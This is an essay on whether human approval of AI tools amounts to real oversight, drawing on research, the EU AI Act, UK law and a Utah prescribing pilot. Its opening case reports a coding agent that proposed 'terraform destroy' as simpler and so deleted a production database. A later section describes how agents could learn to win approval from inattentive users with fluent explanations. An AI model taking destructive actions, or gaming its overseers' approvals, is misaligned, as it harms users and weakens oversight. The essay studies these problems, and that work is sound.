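# Human in the loop: real oversight of AI tools or a cosmetic check

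## What a human in the loop does and what counts as oversight

A human in the loop is a person who must approve or complete each output or action of an AI system before it takes effect, such as a radiologist who signs a report drafted by software or a programmer who confirms each command a coding tool proposes to run. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three fields. In aviation, the human was there to prevent unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, to authorise a consequential act; and in machine learning, to supply answers from which a model could learn. Companies and regulators now use the phrase in all these senses, most often in reply to the worry that an AI system will make a mistake nobody catches, but a person's presence does not by itself show that they could have caught it. The European Union's AI Act makes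 human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems.

Fortune (2026) reported that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running code, when it began to destroy the live site. Grigorev managed the site's servers and database with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a stored record of what exists. A set-up mistake on a new laptop had muddled that record, and the agent was supposed to be deleting duplicates. Partway through, it printed a message proposing to run the command "terraform destroy" instead, saying this would be cleaner and simpler. Grigorev writes in his alexeyondata newsletter post *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that this seemed logical because Terraform had created the resources, so he let the command run. It deleted the production database, the network and the load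 balancers. According to *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Rootly's interview with Grigorev, it also deleted the database's snapshots, and he recovered the data only because Amazon's cloud service had kept a hidden copy.

If a competent person reads an AI tool's proposal, thinks about it and approves it, many organisations would record that as a human check. What would have to be true of the approval for it to count as oversight?

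### In the loop, on the loop

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use a causal test to distinguish a human "in" the loop from one "on" the loop. A person is in the loop if the process can produce no output without them. A person on the loop watches while the system acts by itself, and can stop it. An older scale of automation levels includes both roles. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it allows the human a limited time to veto and then acts. Under the causal test, this changes the human's role in kind, because the computer no longer needs a response before it acts, though the scale treats the change as one more step in machine authority.

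Grigorev's position is hard to place. Rootly writes of a command he approved, which would put him in the loop. But the same interview lists "skip-permissions mode", in which the agent does not wait for consent, among the causes, and Grigorev says he did not stop it, which describes someone on the loop. One person can also hold several positions at once. In an example from Baum and Laux, a driver must confirm each lane change, can override the car's choice of route, and cannot intervene in an emergency stop because it is over too quickly. The driver may still be able to set the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand, which Baum and Laux count as an anticipatory form of being on the loop.

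Even among people who are strictly in the loop, the amount of involvement varies widely. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* borrows a distinction from computability theory, the study of what machines can compute, and treats the human as an outside source of answers that the machine may consult. At the lowest level of involvement, the machine computes its result regardless and the human only monitors it. At the middle level, the machine does all its work and then asks the human one question, and the answer determines the outcome. At the highest level, the machine can consult the human repeatedly and build on each reply. All three are called "human in the loop", although their safety and legal status differ greatly.

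Oversight depends as much on what the person sees as on when the agent asks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves an agent's high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of the commands that carry it out, while an operator who sees every command may miss the important one among hundreds. If the agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, the person has been notified but has no control over that action.

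Contrary to ordinary usage, Baum and Laux conclude that someone who has to click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but is not an overseer. They define an overseer as someone who has been prepared for the job and is in a position to monitor and intervene so as to reduce risk substantially. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, adopt the same taxonomy and say more bluntly that a gate people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". Approval can still be a form of oversight, since the same person can be both in the loop and an overseer. This has become the normal arrangement with AI agents (systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal), because the agent sends its requests to the user who set it to work. Mitchell and colleagues observe that this user has to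 judge whether each step is safe while trying to get a job done. Baum and Laux see a conflict here, because a person who runs a process becomes familiar with it but may lose the distance needed to criticise it.

### Judging oversight by the harm it prevents

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight from a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

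The number of approvals or reviewers matters only insofar as it helps catch errors. A reviewer may reject almost nothing because the system is very good or because they aren't paying attention, so a low rejection rate alone doesn't show whether oversight is working. To find out, one has to know how many errors there were to catch.

Gaube and colleagues therefore treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person has to pick out real signs of trouble among harmless ones. Reviewers can be judged by their hit rate, which is the share of real errors they catch, and their false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs they wrongly reject. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which ten are harmful. A reviewer who approves them all is right 99 per cent of the time but has a hit rate of zero. A more suspicious reviewer who catches eight of the ten and wrongly rejects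 99 of the 990 good ones is right only about 90 per cent of the time but prevents eight harms. Leaving aside the effort of reviewing, the second reviewer's approach is better if a harmful command does more than about twelve times as much harm as a needless rejection. Hit rates can be very low in practice. In a vendor's experiment reported by the programmer Simon Willison, only 13.6 per cent of the paid testers refused a planted dangerous command.

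One common reason for a low hit rate is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. This may not explain Grigorev's case. He allowed the command because he accepted the agent's own argument for it, and nothing in his account suggests that he had contrary evidence and ignored it.

Oversight is hard to judge by how much harm it reduces because, as Baum and Laux acknowledge, nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough". Each organisation therefore has to argue for its own threshold for what counts as "sufficient" in the definition. The standard does at least make clear that the argument should be about harm reduction.

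### One scan, three layers

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers and use a hospital example to show why. An AI tool examines head CT scans for bleeding. It marks suspect regions, gives each scan a probability and moves the urgent ones up the radiologists' worklist. Suppose the hospital changes how it takes scans, and the tool, which was trained on the older kind of image, starts to miss small bleeds.

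In the real-time layer, a radiologist reads one patient's scan. She sees a bleed that the tool did not mark, writes it into the report and calls the neurosurgeons. This is an override, which means rejecting or replacing a single output. It protects this patient but not the next one, whose scan may sit far down the list because the tool found nothing in it. She may also attribute the miss to bad luck, because she can't tell from one case whether the tool made one of its ordinary errors or has become worse.

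At the systemic layer, senior radiologists and safety staff review weeks of results and find that overrides have clustered since the change. They have to separate random variation from a real decline, and then they can suspend the tool for the affected scans, recalibrate it or have it retrained. For this they need system-level control, meaning the ability to reconfigure, retrain or withdraw a system or return it to an earlier version, in addition to overriding single outputs. They also depend on radiologists in the layer below to record when the tool was wrong, because the pattern may never show if those radiologists only correct the reports.

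At the compliance layer, hospital compliance officers and outside regulators check whether practice matches the tool's approved use and the contract. They can demand retraining, restrict the tool to certain patients or withdraw its certification. They are slow and see little clinical detail, but they can act when the hospital has its own reasons to keep the tool running.

The layers are roles, and in a small operation one person may fill several. Grigorev was both the user of his agent and its only real-time overseer. After the deletion he also took up systemic work, and he now exports his backups to storage that Terraform cannot access. Had he done this earlier, it would have limited the damage whatever he told the agent, which is a reason not to judge an organisation's oversight by its approval step alone.

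### Four conditions, and four overseers who each lack one

The definition by harm lets us judge whether oversight has worked, but it doesn't explain why oversight fails. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful explanation, working backwards from the aim of reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a harm only if some action open to them would avert it (causal power), they know that the harm is coming and which action would help (epistemic access), they can carry out that action (self-control), and they want to (fitting intentions). The paper argues that an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold.

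Suppose someone supervising a factory robot sees its arm swing towards a colleague and immediately presses the stop button, but the button doesn't work. This overseer knew what was happening, reacted in time and meant well, and lacked only causal power. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, including those in workplaces that routinely disregard the overseer's actions. How much power is enough depends on the setting. For software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can ignore a recommendation and report the fault to the supplier.

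Grigorev seems to have lacked only epistemic access. He could have halted the agent, nothing in his account suggests that he was distracted, and he had every reason to want his database to survive, but he did not know that the command would delete it. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose, and here Grigorev needed to know only whether the record in the working folder described the duplicates or the live site. Terraform can list what a destroy command will delete before anyone runs it. The agent's explanation could not replace that list because the agent had also proposed the command. Mitchell and colleagues make independent access a general requirement, holding that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only "if the human can independently see into the loop".

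Self-control is a slightly misleading name for what an overseer can lose while watching a fleet of driverless vehicles from a control room. The screens show everything relevant, the remote brake works, and the overseer sincerely wants to prevent a collision. But nothing happens for hours, and an ordinary person's mind wanders. Sterz and colleagues group this with severe lack of sleep, because the overseer no longer controls their own attention. A daydreaming overseer arguably also lacks knowledge, so the failure may not be purely one of self-control. Sterz and colleagues grant that self-control often comes before the other conditions. This order affects the remedy, since more information on the screens would not help this overseer but shorter shifts might.

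The last overseer has the power, knowledge and concentration to do the job but uses them badly. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist in charge of an admissions system who overwrites the results of highly ranked applicants of colour. Milder cases are probably more common. A hiring manager who must invite the best candidates and also correct the software's unfairness has two duties that can conflict. A reviewer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand to avoid explaining the decision.

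Sterz and colleagues equate the first three conditions with moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. This is awkward for organisations that appoint a reviewer mainly to have someone answerable, because a reviewer who lacks the necessary knowledge or power does not meet the conditions for responsibility. Rootly reports that Grigorev accepts accountability for the command and does not blame the tool. One can respect that and hold him responsible for not checking further, but on this account he did not know enough about the situation to answer for the outcome. If an employer withholds the knowledge or power a reviewer needs, the reviewer's signature shifts the blame without reducing the risk.

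All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave words like "sufficient" vague on purpose, because a stop button and an admissions committee require different amounts of each. The dispute about human review is largely about how often real workplaces meet the conditions well enough. Epistemic access covers whether reviewers can recognise a wrong output, and self-control covers whether they can stay attentive through a long run of approvals. Causal power includes the time and authority to step in and the means to change the system itself, while intentions include the reviewer's motives. Overseeing an agent that acts on its own for hours requires more of all four than overseeing a tool that returns one answer at a time.

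Some, including Gaube and colleagues, think human oversight works when an organisation designs it for a particular task, staffs it with trained people and tests whether it reduces harm. Critics such as the researcher Ben Green argue that people mostly cannot do what oversight policies require, so the human check is often cosmetic and lends legitimacy to flawed systems. Others would leave routine checking to automated tests, limits and monitors, and make one named person accountable for the results, with the power to change the system or switch it off.

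## The case that human oversight works when it is designed and tested

Gaube and colleagues accept much of the evidence against human review, including that overseers can miss wrong outputs, intervene badly and add their own biases, but they attribute most of these failures to poor design. In their view oversight "does not arise incidentally", so an organisation has to appoint particular people, train them and give them a recognised place in its structure. If they are right, we can learn little about what a prepared overseer could do from people who were given an approval button only because they happened to be using a tool.

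This way of thinking comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In the Second World War, pilots of the American B-17 bomber sometimes pulled up the landing gear just after touching down, when they had meant to raise the wing flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis traced this apparent carelessness to the two controls, which sat close together and felt alike. He recommended giving them different shapes so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. Defenders of AI oversight look at a missed error in the same way, and ask what the reviewer could see, how long they had and what their employer had told them to do.

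### Making the job possible

An instruction to "check the AI's output" leaves open which errors matter most and what the overseer should do about them. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims an employer might have. In a handover, the person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, so they must already understand the situation. Error detection means recognising a wrong output while the system keeps running normally. Synergy is the most demanding aim, because the overseer must correct bad outputs and leave good ones alone, ideally so that the person and the system together do better than either would alone. A safety driver trained only for handovers has not practised the error detection a radiologist needs.

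Gaube and colleagues also wrote a template to make organisations settle such matters in advance. It records the overseer's goals, authority, thresholds for action and reporting lines. They filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, they found that two people had formal oversight duties and each might leave a problem to the other, which a manager could fix before anything went wrong. But this was an exercise on paper, and they did not measure whether the template reduces harm.

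Reviewers need training in the system's typical errors as well as the subject matter. They can practise on past cases where the system was wrong, committing to a judgement before learning the right answer. They often don't get this feedback in ordinary work. A recruiter, for example, rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Gaube and colleagues add that people who rely on AI may lose the expertise they need to oversee it. Training would then have to be ongoing, and reviewers would have to do some of it without the AI.

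An organisation can calculate how much work a reviewer can handle. If a proper check takes three minutes and a reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, that reviewer can check 120 outputs a day. If the system produces 1,000 a day, the organisation needs nine reviewers, a slower system, or a rule for choosing which outputs to check. Otherwise, reviewers will spend less time on each check so that they can clear the queue.

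In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of three people, all from psychology or computer science, to review student answers that an AI system had graded. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches that used their judgement, such as concentrating on borderline grades or looking for points the AI tended to award wrongly. They also wanted a clearer idea of their role and of how the AI reached its grades, and contact with other overseers. The workshops recorded what participants felt would help, not whether it would have led them to catch more errors.

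Displays are the measure closest to Chapanis's controls. Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into three steps: the relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Grigorev could have asked for the list of what his command would delete, but nothing showed it to him. An approval screen could have shown the words "production database" beside the button, and could have withheld the button until the list had loaded. More information does not always help, though. Gaube and colleagues warn that explanations of an AI's output do not guarantee that people understand it, and a screen full of warnings may make the important one harder to notice.

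### Measuring review with planted errors

Even with all these measures in place, reviewers could still be missing most errors. An organisation can test for this by slipping outputs it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' normal work, counting how many they reject, and removing the rest before they can do harm. Airport security has long done this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. The software tells screeners who press the alarm that the weapon was a test, and records a miss if they don't press it.

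An organisation can plant errors to estimate its reviewers' hit rate, the share of errors they catch, which it can't work out from the ordinary record of rejections. Software engineers have used the same method, called error seeding, to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. Suppose an organisation plants *S* errors, and reviewers catch *s* of them along with *n* real ones. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the total number of real errors is roughly *n* × *S* / *s*. With 40 planted errors, 30 of them caught, and 60 real errors found, the hit rate is 75 per cent and the estimated total is 80, so reviewers missed about 20 real errors.

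The estimate is rough, because catching 30 of 40 planted errors is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 59 to 87 per cent, which would mean between about 9 and 42 real errors were missed. A bigger worry is that real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. Engineers tend to plant mistakes they can think of, and the dangerous ones may be those nobody expected. Frequent tests can also keep reviewers more alert than they would be if errors were rare, so the measured hit rate may hold only while the tests continue, which is a good reason to continue them. An organisation should also track the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything.

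### What Article 14 asks of the provider

European legislators wrote several of these ideas into the AI Act. Article 14, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, mainly binds the provider, the organisation that builds or supplies the system. The provider must design a high-risk system, including suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. It is therefore required in addition to testing and good data. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the product or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

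Under the fourth paragraph, the system must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. For the hospital's tool that looks for bleeding on head scans, this would mean telling radiologists which kinds of scan the supplier tested it on and how often it misses small bleeds. Overseers must also be able to interpret the system's output correctly, for example to know what a probability of 20 per cent implies for the patient.

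The clause on automation bias is weaker. It requires that overseers can "remain aware" of the bias, and a provider could presumably comply by adding a paragraph about it to the manual. But people can know about a bias and still have it, and trials are needed to find out whether warnings or other measures reduce it.

Two clauses require that overseers have the power to intervene. They must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". If someone stops a software agent halfway through rebuilding a network, the site may be in worse condition than if the change had never started or had been completed, so the designer has to work out beforehand what a safe halt would be.

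Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. The benefit depends on how independent the two checks are. If each person misses one false match in five and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25. But two people who look at the same blurred photograph and the same high match score will often make the same mistakes. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match in those fields can deprive someone of their liberty.

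### The deployer's duties and when they begin

A well-designed system still needs someone able to oversee it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Where they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when they use it as instructed, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. They must report a serious incident immediately.

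In the hospital example, these duties would require the hospital to consider whether its new kind of scan suits the tool, and perhaps to suspend the tool once safety staff found a cluster of missed bleeds. Article 26 also lets the deployer organise its own resources and sets no maximum number of cases per reviewer. "Necessary support" could include enough time to do the work, but a regulator or court would have to interpret it that way.

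Neither article applies yet. Under the original Act, most duties for high-risk systems would have begun in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that would help providers comply were late. The Council of the European Union's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The stand-alone group includes systems for recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, and the embedded group includes those in many medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A coding agent such as Grigorev's would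 normally fall outside both groups.

The amendments left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 alone but changed some related rules. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission can now limit Article 14 for some AI systems in products if existing product law gives equal or better protection, but it cannot limit Article 26 in this way. The amended Act also softens the general duty on AI literacy, so organisations must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any particular level. Deployers of high-risk systems must still appoint competent overseers, so the softer duty should not excuse an untrained reviewer.

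### The British test of meaningful involvement

In the United Kingdom, the safeguards a person gets depend on whether a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which amended the country's data protection law, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell them about it and let them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

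This gives organisations a reason not to appoint a token reviewer. A bank cannot avoid the safeguards by having an employee click through a list of refused loans, because the law still treats the refusals as automated. The European articles apply earlier, through duties on how the system is designed and how its overseer is chosen, and they cover risks to safety as well as decisions about individuals.

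A British reviewer could nevertheless pass the test and catch few errors. Someone who reads each file, thinks about it and has the authority to change the result is meaningfully involved on any natural reading, but their involvement won't help the applicant much if the file doesn't contain the evidence that the AI was wrong. The test is whether a person really took part in the decision, which is easier for a court to establish than how well they spotted the system's mistakes.

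### Utah's three stages of review

A pilot in Utah shows how an organisation might reduce human review as evidence builds up. In October 2026 the state allowed an AI from Nolla Health to issue first-time acne prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, which limits the harm any one mistake could do.

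According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Utah added two other AI pilots at the same time as the acne pilot, one for prescription refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy. An earlier pilot, described on the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, also proceeds in phases, but its AI only renews existing prescriptions. The acne pilot is a bolder step because no doctor has already chosen the drug.

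The physician's role changes with each stage. For the first 100 patients, the physician reviews prescriptions beforehand and can prevent a bad one. Once review comes afterwards, the patient may already have used the medicine, and the physician can only limit the damage and report the error so that others avoid it. After the 500th patient, most decisions get no individual review, and the sample is mainly used to monitor the system as a whole.

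If the AI makes an error in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance that a review of *n* cases includes at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table applies this formula to the first 100 patients, the first 500, and a weekly sample of 20 (a size chosen only for illustration). The calculation assumes one decision per patient, unrelated errors, and a physician who recognises every error.

| True error rate | First 100 patients | First 500 patients | One weekly sample of 20 |
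|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 in 100 | 99% | nearly 100% | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 0.2% |

The early stages would almost certainly expose an AI that went wrong in one case out of 20, but probably not one that made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 patients. If the physician finds no errors, a standard calculation gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 3 per cent after 100 patients and below about 0.6 per cent after 500. The assurance is weaker for groups within the 500. If only 50 of them have dark skin, on which some skin conditions look different, finding no errors in those 50 rules out only error rates above roughly 6 per cent.

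The physician will not recognise every error either. If the physician catches half of them, these limits double, to 6 and 1.2 per cent. Planted cases would measure the share of errors the physician catches. Some mistakes also do not show in the record. If the AI fails to ask about pregnancy and the patient does not mention it, a prescription can look reasonable to a physician who reads the same answers. Detecting such mistakes requires other evidence, such as a follow-up call to patients or an independent examination of some of them.

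The weekly sample is also meant to detect changes in the error rate. Suppose an update raises the rate from 1 to 5 per cent. With 20 cases a week, a single error is weak evidence of a change, because one or more would turn up in 18 per cent of weeks even at the old rate. It would be better to investigate whenever four weeks of samples contain three or more errors. This rule would catch the rise within four weeks about 77 per cent of the time, and would raise a false alarm in about 5 per cent of four-week periods if nothing had changed. Meanwhile, the AI would keep prescribing at the higher error rate for a month. A larger sample would shorten the delay, and so would picking out unusual cases, provided the physician also keeps a random sample to estimate the overall rate.

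The numbers 100 and 500 measure how much experience has accumulated, not how well the AI did. A stronger design would make each move to lighter review depend on the errors found, and would return to full review if errors rose. Other terms of the pilot give the company reasons to be careful. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months from launch, requires an effective plan for monitoring risks, and provides for outside auditors to receive data for statistical checks. The company cannot use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause, and the state expressly does not endorse the technology.

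### Knowing when to use the stop button

A sceptic could accept all this and still object that a law can require that someone has the power to stop a system, but cannot ensure that they know when to use it. Grigorev could have stopped his agent but did not know that he should. In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) makes a related complaint about the requirement for competent, trained overseers with authority: "Nobody says how exactly to do that or enforce it."

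European law addresses overseers' knowledge as well as their power. Article 14 requires that overseers can understand and interpret the system, and Article 26 requires that they are competent. The amended AI Act provides for Commission guidelines on applying both articles, and Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has a guideline on human oversight under Article 14. But a person can have plenty of training and instructions and still fail to recognise a wrong output.

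The defenders' better reply is that an organisation can settle part of the judgement in advance. Gaube and colleagues note that policy can determine some interventions beforehand and leave others to the overseer's expertise at the time. An overseer applying a rule such as "suspend the tool if three errors appear in four weeks" only has to count correctly and have permission to act. For judgements that no rule can settle, the organisation can measure overseers' hit rate. A regulator who wanted proof of effective oversight could ask for that figure instead of a training certificate. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explicitly requires such a test, and this seems the largest gap in the European approach. Gaube and colleagues also warn that it is hard to turn the legal requirements into criteria a regulator can check.

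The objection is strongest for kinds of failure nobody anticipated, because no rule covers them and no planted error resembles them. When a system is too fast or complex, a person may be unable to catch even a familiar failure. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI systems interact, and suggest that such systems may also need limits built in before deployment.

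## The case that the human check is often cosmetic

Defenders of human oversight treat a missed error as a fault in how the reviewer's job is designed, which an employer could fix. Some critics reply that automation itself takes away the skill and knowledge a reviewer needs, so better screens and training can only partly solve the problem. Others argue that the check does harm even when reviewers do their best, because organisations use it to justify adopting bad systems and then blame the reviewer when those systems fail.

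### What automation leaves for people to do

The older argument comes from the process industries, such as chemicals and power generation. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) begins with a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. These failures often happen in circumstances nobody planned for, so the remaining work is harder than the work the designer automated.

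Meanwhile the operator gets less practice. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Someone who has watched a machine do this for years may have become a beginner again, and researchers have since measured skill loss among people who work with AI. Operators also gradually forget how the plant behaves, because people easily recall only what they use often. Even an operator who remembered everything would not know the plant's current state in enough detail. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

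Operators take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual and a lighter workload, but automation has left them with less skill and the emergency gives them more to do. As the machine improves, failures become rarer and operators get even less practice, so Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also worried that the next generation of operators would lack the experience of those monitoring plants in 1983, who had mostly learned by running them manually. Mitchell and colleagues have the same worry about people who use AI agents for work they never learned to do themselves.

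### Checking a machine that does the job better

Companies often install an automatic system because it does a job better than a person, then ask a person to make sure it does the job properly. Bainbridge argues that if the computer decides faster and takes more factors into account, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. They can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no clear basis for choosing between its answer and their own when the two differ, which is why Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task".

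Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 per cent of the time, a reviewer working alone is right 85 per cent of the time, and the two make mistakes independently. They will disagree in 18.5 per cent of cases, and the system will be right in about 77 per cent of those. A reviewer who overrides the system at every disagreement lowers accuracy from 95 to 85 per cent, and one who never overrides it adds nothing. To improve on the system, the reviewer has to know which disagreements come from their own mistakes. Green (2021) makes a similar argument about public agencies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. They adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the staff to control its quality, which is harder than making the prediction.

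This argument works best when the only way to check an answer is to work it out again, but many answers are easier to check than to produce. Grigorev could have read the list of what his agent's command would delete without retracing the agent's reasoning. A reviewer may also have information that the system lacks. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) imagine software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can correct the estimate, even if the software usually estimates risk more accurately.

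### How agents weaken the people who approve their work

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have revived Bainbridge's problem and that current designs make it worse. An agent produces plans, commands and accounts of its reasoning faster than its user can read them, so users take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite experienced developers who trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Such shortcuts save time and may do no immediate harm, but "oversight degrades the overseer", in the researchers' words, because the user learns less about the work and is then less able to judge the next request.

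Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop that Bainbridge's factories did not have. Developers may train or evaluate an agent using its users' approvals. If tired users approve fluent explanations without reading them and the developer counts those approvals as successes, later versions may produce more such explanations, even if nobody intends it. Mitchell and colleagues do not show that this has happened to any particular agent, but they cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily.

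They ask developers to make some approvals harder and others unnecessary. An interface could have users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that they don't simply adopt it. Before a risky step, it could have them state the assumption behind their approval, or offer several options instead of one to accept or reject. To reduce the number of requests, developers would define what the agent may do without asking, group related changes into a single review, and automate checks that require no judgement.

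Employers would have to change reviewers' working conditions as well. They would schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They would stop setting output targets that discourage careful review, and would appoint reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. With coding agents, this would mean that users no longer approved the steps of their own tasks. Employers would also plant known errors and watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure instead of checking well.

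They drew most of these ideas from research on other kinds of automation and added a few of their own, but they did not test whether the ideas together keep an agent's overseer competent. Users may not welcome these ideas, since early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. A company that sells an agent as a way to save time also has little commercial reason to slow its customers down.

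### A person without a defined role

A system that combines a person and a machine can have the weaknesses of both as easily as the strengths. Lawmakers often expect the strengths, reasoning that machines are better at repetitive work and people at judging context. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The person slows the machine down and may add bias to decisions that were at least consistent, while the machine's speed leaves the person too little time for the judgement they were included to provide. Passing work between them also creates new errors, for example when an alert is unclear or a handover comes too late.

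Crootof and colleagues blame this partly on laws that require a human but don't define the human's role. They list nine possible roles. A person may be there to correct errors, keep things running in a breakdown, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, or take responsibility for it. The person may also slow the process down, help others use the system, keep a job that automation would otherwise remove, or serve as proof that somebody did something.

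A human in the loop can serve different roles, which require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains a refusal to an applicant must understand the decision but need not be able to change it. Someone who absorbs legal liability only has to be present. If the law doesn't specify a role, a company can choose the cheapest.

A person can also have a formal role in a decision that other rules make impractical to exercise. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before they prescribe opioids and other controlled drugs. The company that created it insists that its risk score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution, so many doctors will follow the score even when they think it is wrong.

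A person who catches no errors can still be useful in another role. Some people would want a human judge to sentence them even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately, because they want someone to hear them and give reasons. The judge's presence is cosmetic only if the court presents it as protection against the algorithm's mistakes.

### How a human check can excuse a bad system

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, fourteen emphasise the official's discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can avoid a rule against solely automated decisions by adding a person who does almost nothing. Discretion helps only if officials can tell when the algorithm is wrong, and in his reading of the research,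 they mostly can't, and their overrides often make decisions worse. Meaningful involvement usually means that officials have the authority to disagree, understand the system and consider other evidence. Many already have the authority, but Green finds little evidence that explanations or training get them to understand the system or consider other evidence.

Green's second charge is that a human check that doesn't work makes governments more willing to use bad systems. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of concerns to accompany the score and relied on judges' discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that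 this reasoning is circular, since a tool can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. He thinks the court should have decided whether COMPAS was good enough to influence sentences, and that it avoided the question by appealing to discretion.

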